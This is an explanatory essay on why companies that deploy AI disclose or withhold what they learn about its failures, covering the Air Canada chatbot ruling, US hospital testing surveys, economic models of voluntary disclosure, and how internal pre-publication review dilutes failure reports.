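# Why companies that deploy AI publish or withhold what they learn about its failures

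## What companies learn about the failures of AI they use

Most organisations that use AI did not build it. A hospital buys software that predicts which patients will deteriorate, a bank licenses a model that scores loan applicants, and a retailer puts a chatbot on its website. Each then uses the system on real people and learns over months how it goes wrong. The organisation largely decides for itself whether to tell anyone outside, and its decision depends on law, money, internal rules and what its rivals do.

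Most of the terms in this section come from a dispute over an airline ticket. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022 while looking for a flight after his grandmother died. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking, but airline employees later told him that he could not. The tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and CTV News reported damages of $650.88. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the ruling leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI, but the terms apply equally to chatbots that do.

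Air Canada was the **deployer**, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers, whether or not it built the system. The **provider** builds the system and supplies it. One firm can be both. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a company that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name also counts as a provider.

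A **model failure** is an output or action of an AI system that is wrong, unsafe or unfair for the use at hand. The misleading answer would have been a failure even if Moffatt had ignored it. An **AI incident** happens when an AI system causes harm, either by itself or through what people do because of it. The answer led to one when Moffatt relied on it and lost money. A **near miss** is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't, because someone caught it or it had no effect. The airline would have had a near miss if an employee had corrected the answer before Moffatt booked.

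Definitions of an AI incident differ. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared existing definitions and found that most official ones cover only harm that has happened. This is true of the definitions used by the AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses, as the literature on industrial safety does. A company that logs only harm keeps no record of the wrong answers its staff corrected in time. The AI Act's reporting duties have a higher threshold, which a misquoted fare would not meet. They apply only to a "serious incident": a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or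 serious harm to property or the environment.

### What a deployer sees and what it misses

The provider knows how it trained the model and may see traffic from all its customers, but the deployer knows what happened after the system was used. The deployer has records of complaints and refunds, notes in which nurses or claims handlers overrode the system's recommendations, and eventually outcomes, such as whether a patient fell ill or a borrower repaid. It often holds logs of the system's behavior and can test the system on its own records, which the provider usually cannot access. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single party can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread among cloud companies, developers and the businesses that build on a model's outputs. Automated monitoring does not fully solve this problem. In an analysis of generative AI cloud services that they cite,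 people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Some failures are hard for anyone but the deployer to see. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias* describes how clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco's health system looked into a scheduling tool that came with their electronic health record software. The tool estimated who would miss an appointment, using data including ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and the software then double-booked those slots. If both patients turned up, both got less time with the clinician. Even perfectly accurate predictions could have led to unfair results, because the harm came from how the clinic would use them. The health system chose to offer patients who were likely to miss appointments flexible hours, telehealth visits and help with transport.

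Local testing can also contradict a vendor's figures. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on evaluating medical AI, cites a model that the records company Epic sells to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On patients outside the original evaluation, the model had an AUROC of 0.63, far below its advertised performance. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

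A company that deploys AI may not know its failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, because complaints are a poor guide to the number of failures. Suppose a retailer's chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month and 50 customers complain of a wrong answer. Those 50 complaints could mean 500 failures, a rate of 0.5%, if one in ten misinformed customers complains, or 10,000 failures, a rate of 10%, if only one in 200 does. To find out, the retailer has to pay someone who knows its refund policy to check a random sample of conversations. Checking a sample may not be enough when the AI makes predictions, because some predictions can't be compared with what would have happened. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. If doctors treat a patient early because of an alert and the predicted illness never develops, the hospital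 may be unable to tell whether the alert was wrong or the treatment worked.

### How many hospitals test

There are unusually good figures on how many US hospitals test the AI they use. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Of those that did, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning errors that fall more heavily on some groups of patients than on others.

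Both numbers are widely cited, usually without the qualifier that they count only hospitals that had tested *most or all* of their models. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports this correctly. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from the US government's health-technology office, ONC, gives the wording of the question, which asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated, from "all" down to "none", with "don't know" as another option. If we count every hospital that had tested at least a few models, the 2023 figures rise to 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias. The common reading that four in ten hospitals never checked whether their models worked is therefore too harsh.

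By 2024 the stricter measure had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, while the looser one had barely changed, at 82% and 74%. Hospitals that already tested their models were testing more of them. Nearly all the hospitals that did not report testing answered "don't know" rather than saying they had tested nothing. Those answers came from 15% of hospitals using these models for accuracy and 21% for bias. The respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically its chief information officer. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which used the same 2024 survey, found that about a third of the hospitals using predictive models carried out none of three checks (accuracy, bias, monitoring after launch) for most of their models.

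Money and size explain much of the difference in how much hospitals test their AI models. In ONC's 2024 figures, 76% of hospitals in a larger system had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals, and the gap had widened since 2023. Hospitals that built their own models tested more often than those that bought them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risk also tested more often than those that used them for billing. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) notes that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that a small hospital is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances.

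Hospitals reported all of this themselves, and a "yes" does not show how rigorous the test was. The questions on predictive AI covered only whether an evaluation took place, not what the hospital found or whom it told.

### Where a finding can go

A hospital might test its sepsis model and find that it misses far more cases than the vendor's brochure implies. The hospital could keep the finding to itself, tell the vendor, report it in confidence to a regulator or an industry body, or make it public. It may well do more than one of these.

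A hospital that keeps what it learns about an AI model's failures private can still act on it by changing the alert threshold, warning its staff or switching the model off. This helps its own patients and spares its managers awkward questions, but it leaves every other hospital using the same model unwarned.

Telling the vendor about a fault can help other hospitals that use the same system, because the vendor can correct it for all its customers. The vendor also gets free testing and considerable control over who else hears about the fault. In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act will require a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system to inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Deployers will also have to keep any system logs they control for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, an annotated copy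 of the text, gives the postponed start dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I. Article 26 does not require deployers to publish an account of the incident.

A regulator or industry body that collects confidential reports from many deployers can spot patterns in failures that look like bad luck to each deployer alone. According to a summary by Palmieri and colleagues, the Joint Commission (the main US hospital accreditor) and the Coalition for Health AI (an industry-backed group) recommend that hospitals voluntarily report AI safety events to independent bodies, with identifying details removed. Deployers benefit because they learn from one another without exposing themselves. Injured patients may benefit little, and may never find out that software played a part.

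Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, explain why such schemes so often promise secrecy. Companies will not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them for the contents, so few reporting systems manage both to learn from accidents and to hold someone responsible for them. They propose a separate system for each purpose. The US Federal Aviation Administration goes further, with at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, from pilots to airport staff.

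Publishing a finding in a paper, post, dataset or public filing, where anyone can read it, helps the most people. Other hospitals can check their own copy of the model, buyers can compare products, researchers can look for the cause, and patients can ask whether the failure affected them. Hardly any of these people pay the hospital for publishing, and some may sue it. This imbalance shapes companies' financial incentives to disclose failures. Many failures are never considered for publication because nobody detected them or wrote them down.

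### How deployers differ from frontier labs

Public debate about openness in AI mostly concerns **frontier labs** such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. An ordinary deployer differs from these labs in what it can say and what it gains by saying it.

Companies that deploy AI usually buy the model. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025. Of those, 88% used models from third-party developers and 75% used models from their records vendor. About half reported models of their own, but Richwine, Everson and Nong think most of these are adaptations of commercial products. A hospital that buys a model can show that it fails on the hospital's patients, but often cannot explain why. Anything the hospital publishes is also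 a statement about a supplier it depends on.

Deployers also don't sell research, and they usually gain less from publishing it than AI labs do. Frontier labs publish constantly, and papers help them recruit and build their reputations. A retailer that writes up its chatbot's mistakes gets no comparable benefit, though a university hospital might, because publishing is part of its work. But the labs publish little about failures in everyday use. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025) used a language model to sort papers from five leading AI companies and six US research institutions by subject. Only 4% of the companies' safety research dealt with risks that may appear once people use a product, such as medical or financial harm. Knowledge of these failures would therefore have to come largely from deployers.

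The third difference is that a deployer deals directly with the customers, patients or borrowers whom a failure hurts, and they know whom to sue. Pinsent Masons reported that Air Canada conceded the chatbot's information was "misleading" but argued that the chatbot had also linked to the correct rule. According to Law360, the tribunal thought the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The argument failed. Since the case depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care, an earlier internal memo listing the chatbot's errors could have helped Moffatt prove his claim.

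Internal review, law, reputation and competition all affect whether a company publishes an AI failure it has found. An employee who wants to publish normally needs approval from managers, lawyers and communications staff, any of whom can delay or soften the text. The company may fear lawsuits, in which opponents can demand internal documents, and its contracts may restrict what it can disclose about a vendor's product. Customers and investors may punish it for admitting a failure or, in some circumstances, punish it more for concealing one. Competition usually discourages publication because rivals can learn from the failure or use it in a sales pitch, but a company may also publish to win trust or to set the standard by which buyers judge its competitors.

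## When staying silent pays

Economic theory starts from the prediction that almost every company that knows how good its product is will end up telling buyers, even though keeping quiet about a bad test result looks safer. This prediction depends on assumptions about what buyers know and what publishing costs. When one of those assumptions fails, some companies profit from silence.

### Why silence should not work

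Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a monopolist who sells apples in boxes that hold between zero and 100. He knows the number in each box and cannot lie about it, but he can make the label as vague as he likes. If he promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

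The argument also works step by step across many sellers. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* uses the example of students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose only students above 3.8 reveal their grades. An employer will guess that a silent student has the average of the rest, 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing their grades too. The average of the silent students then drops to 2.45, which gives the next group a reason to reveal theirs. This continues until only the student with 2.0 has no reason to do so. Economists call this process **unravelling**.

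This result does not depend on the numbers. Suppose buyers pay a price P for a silent firm's product. Every firm whose product is worth more than P publishes, so the silent firms' products are worth at most P, and less than P on average. Buyers are overpaying, and they will keep lowering the price until it reaches the value of the worst product.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a customer, and called the customer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He stated that the result requires communication to cost nothing and the customer to be able to detect when the salesman is holding something back, in effect checking the statement "I have reported everything I know."

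If the market for AI worked like Grossman's model, a hospital would assume that a vendor with no outside test of its sepsis software was selling the worst software available. Vendors would publish their tests even if no law required it, so a disclosure law would add nothing to a law against lying.

### Hiding among firms that have not tested

Unravelling fails if buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has anything to report. A retailer that gives no error rate for its chatbot may have measured a bad one, or may never have checked. Milgrom mentioned this possibility but did not explore it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information that would change the firm's price but not its future earnings. In his model, as Smith presents it, some managers know nothing and can't prove it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are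 penalties for nondisclosure* concludes that sellers with sufficiently bad news can mimic sellers with no news.

To work out how many firms can hide their results, suppose that quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, that a share p of firms has tested, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A tested firm publishes if its quality is above the price buyers pay a silent firm and stays silent if it is below, so that price is the cutoff, t.

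The silent firms include all the untested ones, a share 1 − p with an average quality of 1/2. They also include the tested firms below the cutoff, a share pt with an average quality of t/2. Setting the average quality of the whole silent group equal to t gives

t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

which rearranges to

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

and has one positive solution:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

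With p = 0.75, t = (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1/3. To check this, take 100 firms. The 25 untested firms have an average quality of 1/2. The worst third of the 75 tested firms (25 firms) also stay silent, and their average quality is 1/6. The average across all 50 silent firms is 1/3, which matches the price. Buyers pay the right price for the silent firms as a group, but on average they pay the tested ones twice what their products are worth and the untested ones a third less than theirs are worth.

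The same formula gives the results for other levels of testing:

| Firms that have tested | Tested firms that stay silent | Silent firms per 100 | Silent firms per 100 hiding a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 44% | 80 | 16 |
| 75% | 33% | 50 | 25 |
| 96% | 17% | 20 | 16 |
| 99% | 9% | 10 | 9 |

As testing spreads, each tested firm becomes more likely to publish, but the number of hidden bad results rises at first because more firms have results to hide. That number peaks when three-quarters of firms have tested. If that share were 71%, ONC's stricter 2024 figure for accuracy testing in hospitals, about 35% of the tested hospitals would stay silent. Real quality isn't spread evenly from 0 to 1, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that hospitals may be near the point where the number of hidden results peaks.

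Smith shows that in Dye's model, when quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance that a firm publishes does not depend on the average quality that buyers expect or on how widely quality varies. Firms that buyers expect to be better are therefore no more likely to publish. For example, patients expect more from a famous hospital, so a mediocre result disappoints them more, and the hospital has as much reason to hide its worst results as an obscure one does.

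Dye's central assumption, that outsiders cannot tell whether a firm has tested, fits most deployers. Some hospitals could not tell ONC whether they had tested their own models, and a patient is much less likely to know. In Dye's model, requiring every firm to state whether it has tested, though not what it found, would be enough to bring out the results. Tested firms could no longer pass for untested ones, and unravelling would then lead them to disclose what they found. But some firms might respond by not testing.

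### When publishing costs something

A firm sometimes withholds results even when buyers know it has them. *Discretionary Disclosure*, a 1983 paper by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, explains this by the cost of disclosure. As Zhu (2015) summarizes the model, the manager chooses a threshold, releases information above it and withholds information below it. For a deployer, the cost might be staff time, help to competitors or the risk that a plaintiff uses the report in court.

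Take the same range of quality, but let every firm know its own quality and pay c to publish it. A firm with quality x publishes if x − c is at least the price of silence. Firms below the cutoff t have an average quality of t/2, so the firm exactly at the cutoff satisfies

t − c = t/2

and the cutoff is t = 2c. If c = 0.1, the worst fifth of firms stay silent. A firm with quality 0.2 receives 0.1 after paying to publish, and silent firms, whose average quality is 0.1, receive the same. Once c reaches 0.5, no firm publishes.

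More precise information has the opposite effect. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) cites a later result by Verrecchia that the threshold falls as information becomes more precise, because withholding it then hurts the firm more. A hospital could therefore withhold the results of a small, ambiguous pilot more easily than those of a large evaluation that outsiders knew about.

The cost of publishing also gives firms in an industry a shared reason to stay silent. Buyers pay for expected quality, so publication moves money between firms without raising the average price. With c = 0.1, the average price is 0.5 whether or not firms publish, but 80% of firms pay 0.1 each to publish, which leaves the average firm with 0.42. Smith points out that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Without such a commitment, a firm with a good result publishes anyway, because buyers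 would otherwise assume the result was bad. Smith adds that publication may still benefit society if the firm's cost comes from revealing information that competitors can use.

Smith suggests a rough way to tell which model applies. If managers clearly have the information, disclosure costs are the more likely reason for silence, as in Verrecchia's model. Firms often redact contracts that they must file with the US securities regulator, and they know what those contracts contain. If outsiders can't tell whether results exist yet, as with a biotech company's trials, Dye's model fits better. A bank that has used the same credit model for ten years must know how many of its borrowers defaulted, so Verrecchia's model seems to fit its silence. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a retailer with a new chatbot has any results yet, so Dye's model is the closer fit.

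Many deployers probably stay silent both because outsiders can't tell whether they have tested and because publishing is costly. If three-quarters of firms have tested, a publishing cost of 0.1 raises the cutoff below which they withhold results from 0.33 to 0.44. Requiring firms to admit that they have tested would then lead only some of the silent ones to publish, because the cost of publishing would remain.

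### Buyers who trust silence too much

The reasoning so far depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) tested whether people do this in a laboratory game. A sender privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should report it, and receivers should treat silence as a 1.

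In the experiment, senders reported the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones. How much they withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to guess, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders exploited this mistake. The experiment is good evidence about how people read silence because it removed every other reason to withhold: senders knew the number, receivers knew that senders knew it, and reporting was free. It doesn't show how large the effect is for a hospital or a bank, where experts do much of the buying.

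Even a small share of credulous buyers can let many firms stay silent. In the earlier example, every firm knows its quality and publishing is free. If a fifth of buyers treat a silent firm as average, worth 0.5, and a silent firm receives the average of what all buyers would pay, the worst sixth of firms now stay silent. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* reports a similar effect in a model of product safety. A small fraction of naive customers, who always buy as if the product were very safe, raises profits for both safer and less safe products and weakens the incentive to disclose.

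Feedback made the laboratory receivers more sceptical, but people affected by AI seldom get any. If a credit model wrongly rejects a borrower, the borrower doesn't find out about the mistake and so never learns to distrust a bank that publishes no error rates.

*Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist some of whose customers don't know that its product might have harmful effects. The larger this group, the less likely the firm is to disclose, since a warning would alert people who had no worries. The firm discloses more if it can direct its warning only to customers who already know about the risk. The finding applies well to AI, because a patient may not know that software helped to set an appointment or flag a risk. It also suggests why a vendor might discuss a fault with the hospitals that buy its model but not with their patients.

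### Choosing not to test

Rules that force companies to disclose what they learn about their products' risks can discourage them from investigating, because a company can't publish, or be caught hiding, a result it never obtained. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) finds that mandatory disclosure is better for consumers if firms' knowledge of the risks is held fixed. But firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results, so society might be better off under the voluntary rule.

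In the earlier example, where three-quarters of firms are tested, a firm that tests can publish a good result, or hide a bad one and receive 1/3. It receives 5/9 on average, while an untested firm receives 1/3, so testing is worth about 0.22 before the cost of the test. Now suppose the law requires every tested firm to publish, and buyers trust that firms comply. Buyers then assume that a silent firm is untested and pay it 0.5. A tested firm receives a price equal to its true quality, which also averages 0.5. Testing no longer raises the price a firm can expect, so a firm will test only if the results help it improve the product or avoid harm.

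The effect depends on who pays for harm. In the working-paper version, Polinsky and Shavell found that the same results hold under negligence, where a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, where a firm pays even if it was careful, it gains nothing by either revealing or hiding risks, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. The ruling against Air Canada depended on reasonable care, so the negligence result is the relevant one for cases like Moffatt's.

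Economists disagree about whether more testing is always good. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose. A seller may pay to learn early what the buyer would have found out anyway, in order to get a better price, although nobody is better off overall. Information about AI failures is usually more valuable because a hospital, for example, can act on it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that the case for mandatory disclosure weakens if owners know more than buyers even before investigating. Deployers often do, because they see the complaints first.

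The risk of blame is another reason not to test. If a hospital tests its model for bias, finds some and keeps using it, an injured patient's lawyer may be able to prove that the hospital knew. The lawyer would have no such evidence against a hospital that never tested. If testing doesn't attract patients, even a small risk of blame may deter a hospital from doing it. But ignorance is an unreliable defence, because a court may decide that a careful hospital would have tested.

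A missing test is not always deliberate. Independent hospitals, for instance, probably test less because they lack money and staff; they have no obvious reason to fear blame more than hospitals in larger systems do. Strategic ignorance is more plausible when a company has the data and analysts to run the test but never does.

### Failure reports as a public good

Even a company with no fear of blame may see little point in publishing. A report on how a model failed is a **public good** because reading it doesn't use it up and, once it is public, the author can't easily restrict it to those who pay. The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's *AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that an organisation bears the full burden of disclosure but gets only a fraction of the benefit. Its best course is therefore to read other organisations' reports and publish as few of its own as possible. The working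 paper offers no data on how much this reduces reporting, though the reasoning is standard economics.

Suppose that 200 hospitals use the same sepsis model, and one of them discovers that the model misses more cases after a software update. Writing and clearing a public report would cost that hospital $40,000 and save each of the others $2,000 in testing. The other 199 hospitals would gain $398,000 in total, almost ten times the cost, but the hospital that publishes would get none of it. Each hospital therefore wants the report to exist but would prefer that another hospital write it.

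Larger organisations don't necessarily publish what they learn. A chain that runs the model at 50 sites gains more from investigating a fault than a single site would, but it can warn all its sites with an internal memo. The vendor also has a strong reason to collect reports from all its customers and little reason to make them public. A lesson can therefore reach many users privately without being published.

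Even where unravelling works, it does little to help others learn from a firm's failures. It pushes the firm to reveal how good its product is, which requires only a single number. A hospital could publish a mediocre accuracy score without explaining which patients the model missed or why, though that explanation would help another hospital avoid the same failure.

### How well the theory fits AI deployers

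Unravelling depends on buyers rewarding good results. A hospital choosing between two sepsis models might well do so, and it can refuse to sign until the vendor shares its test results. Most people affected by a deployer's AI have no such power. Passengers choose an airline for its fares and routes, and few would pay more for an accurate chatbot. Vendors selling to large, expert customers are therefore under much more pressure to disclose than deployers dealing with the public.

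Claims must also be easy to check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. An AI model's accuracy figure is somewhere in between. It is a definite number, but it depends on which patients the developer tested, as Epic's sepsis model showed, and outsiders need access to data to check it. Grossman suggests that sellers can offer a warranty when buyers can't verify quality but can see when a product breaks down, and that buyers should suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. An airline could promise to honour whatever its chatbot tells customers about fares, but Air Canada fought Moffatt's claim.

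The basic models treat quality as a single scale, but an AI system can be accurate overall and unfair to one group of patients. Milgrom considered a salesman who has more data than a customer can absorb. The salesman reports the most favourable pieces, and the customer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A vendor with twenty test results can likewise publish only its three best. Hotz, an economist at Duke University, shows that when products have several attributes and customers want different things, even a high-quality firm may stay silent when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price, and competition then cuts every firm's profits.

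A firm may also want to give different audiences different impressions, such as looking profitable to investors but less so to a tax authority (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Uncertainty about what the audience wants does not by itself stop unravelling, because firms can still be ranked by how much they expect to gain from disclosure. A hospital faces a similar conflict when a failure report would reassure an accreditor but frighten patients.

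Verrecchia's assumption of a fixed disclosure cost is too simple for AI failures. Smith notes that critics of the model often say the cost should depend on the firm's value. For a deployer, reporting a harmless glitch might take only the time needed to write it up, while reporting that a model injured patients could bring lawsuits. Silence should then be most common where the findings are most serious, and so most useful to others.

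The theory also predicts too much silence in at least one respect. Smith cites a 2020 analysis by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often managers forecast bad news. The models assume that managers care only about the short-term price. Real managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear a lawsuit for withholding bad news too long. Grossman left long-term relationships out of his model to make the case for silence as strong as possible. A bank or a hospital expects to deal with the same people for years, and may lose more if those people discover that it concealed a failure.

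## Review before a company publishes a finding

An employee who finds a failure usually has to pass **pre-publication review**, the company's internal approval process, before releasing a paper, post or talk about it. Each reviewer has different concerns, so the published account can end up much vaguer than the draft even if none of them set out to hide the failure. Economic models leave out this process when they treat a firm as a single decision-maker.

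Suppose an analyst at a hospital chain checks a sepsis model after the vendor updates it. The model missed 36 of the last 180 patients who developed sepsis before the update and 60 of the first 180 after it. Her draft names the vendor, gives both counts and concludes that the update delayed treatment. The draft then goes to her manager, the research office, patent staff, lawyers, privacy officers, the communications department and perhaps the vendor. The order varies, and in a small company one person may do several of these jobs.

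### The manager and the research office

A manager who reviews the paper may fear that it makes their department look slow to notice the problem. The manager can delay publication by asking for three more months of data or a stricter statistical test, and such requests are hard to refuse because they are often reasonable.

The choice of statistical test can determine whether a company has a finding. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta, a large developer. A collaboration with the company estimated that leaving its platform reduced votes for Donald Trump in 2020 by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the platform had no effect.) After a correction for testing many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076, which is not significant at the usual cutoff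 of 0.05. Meta had used a cutoff of 0.1 in a study of its benefits to well-being, and the effect on votes would have been significant by that standard. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, but it creates bias when a company does it only for unfavorable results.

HCA Healthcare's *PubCLEAR Guide* sets out the clearance rules for all research, not just on AI, in the residency programmes of a large US hospital chain. A paper needs a project number from an earlier registration, and approval from both the author's training programme and a divisional research director. HCA denies clearance if the authors obtained its health data outside the standard procedure. These rules suit planned research better than failures that staff notice in routine work. A nurse who kept her own tally of missed alerts might have to register a project and collect the data again.

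### Patents, lawyers and privacy

Patent staff mostly ask for a delay, so that the company can apply for a patent before a paper reveals the invention. In many countries, revealing it first destroys the right to a patent. Staff who protect trade secrets ask for deletions, which may include the details that explain a failure, such as the alert threshold or the data the model uses.

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings with the labs told Reuters that the information the labs most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies.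 Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts.

Lawyers read the draft as an opponent in court would. They may suggest replacing "the update delayed treatment", which is close to an admission that the software harmed patients, with "treatment began later in the period after the update". The weaker wording may also be more accurate, because the hospital could have changed its staffing in the same month. Legal privilege may keep the lawyers' comments on the draft secret, but it does not protect the published paper.

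Legal advice can also keep researchers from making a finding in the first place. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe documents that four Meta employees submitted to the US Congress, alleging that the company hid research on risks to children in its apps and virtual-reality products. The employees said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using the devices, and that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta responded that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because the same deletion could hide harm or protect privacy.

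Privacy officers have the clearest legal grounds for changing a paper. HCA's guide lists 18 kinds of identifier that authors must remove under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They include admission and discharge dates more precise than the year, most places smaller than a state, and device serial numbers. The analyst needs dates to show that the misses began after the update, so she might have to group patients into "before" and "after". If she wanted to describe one patient whom the model missed, HCA would require the patient's signed consent. To get it, she might have to tell the patient that software had played a part.

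### Communications and the vendor

Communications staff fear a headline that names the company. They tend to work on the title and tone, and may ask for a paragraph on what the company has done about the problem. HCA also tells authors to make sure figures such as infection rates match those it has already reported publicly, or to explain how the calculation differs. This prevents confusion, but an author who finds a worse number has more to explain.

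HCA treats its costs as confidential and suggests that authors give percentages instead. If a reviewer did the same with error counts, the sepsis paper would report that the model caught 67% of cases without saying that this came from 180 patients. Readers could not judge how reliable the figure was, because the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way with 180 patients but would be about 22 with 18.

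The *Corporate Communications Handbook* of GitLab, a software company, mainly covers who may speak for the company. Employees need the communications team's approval to speak on GitLab's behalf in an interview, podcast, blog or talk, or even in a public issue on GitLab.com, where users and developers discuss faults. They also need express approval before sharing sensitive information. GitLab's *External Materials Compliance Checklist* also requires every statement to be true and not misleading.

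HCA requires authors to include a disclaimer that the paper gives their own views and not necessarily the company's, although the company has approved its release. Its stated grounds for denial are mostly procedural, such as plagiarism, improperly obtained data or prior publication. They do not include an unfavourable result, but HCA may send a paper containing "potentially sensitive information" to a clinical expert for further review. Comparable rules from banks and retailers are hard to find in public.

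Companies often consult the vendor last. HCA tells authors to avoid naming vendors unless the names are scientifically relevant. Even then, authors will probably need permission from the person at HCA responsible for the purchasing contract, in case the paper violates an agreement or "business expectations". If a paper on an AI failure doesn't name the vendor, other hospitals can't tell whether they use the same model.

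By this stage the analyst's draft might read, "A commercial prediction tool showed reduced sensitivity in a local sample." That sentence would be accurate but of very little use to another hospital.

### A contract that limited the vendor's power

Pymetrics, which supplied hiring algorithms to employers, accepted much less control over a study of its products. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) prints the data contract in full. The company had 30 days to review a paper and could demand the removal of confidential information only. It could ask for up to 30 more days to file patents. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have the paper record its efforts. It also had to let the academics publish enough about the data to report their results completely and accurately.

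The academics then published a finding that was worse for pymetrics than its own research. Company researchers had pooled applications across all jobs and found no gap large enough to attract scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled the data: the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators generally look for a ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and pooling had hidden large gaps in some jobs among smaller gaps in others. Of the 772 positions with enough data, the algorithms had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 82, or 10.6%.

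Even this contract let either side withdraw with 30 days' notice, after which the university would have to stop using the data. So although Pymetrics could not veto a finished paper, it could have stopped the research before there was one. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their results may discourage other vendors from sharing data. The study is strong evidence that a vendor can accept limits on its review, but it offers little evidence about how companies treat their own employees, who cannot negotiate as a university can.

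### How a paper dies without a refusal

HCA's reviewers take an average of 30 days, according to its guide, and HCA Healthcare's *Browse Journals and Peer-Reviewed Series* page gives the same figure for the first response in 2026. The reviewers handle papers, including revised versions, in order of arrival, so a paper that needs three rounds would take about 90 days at the average speed, plus the time spent on revisions. Full manuscripts also need clinical review, which takes longer. HCA offers no faster route, does not guarantee a date and warns authors that they may miss conference deadlines.

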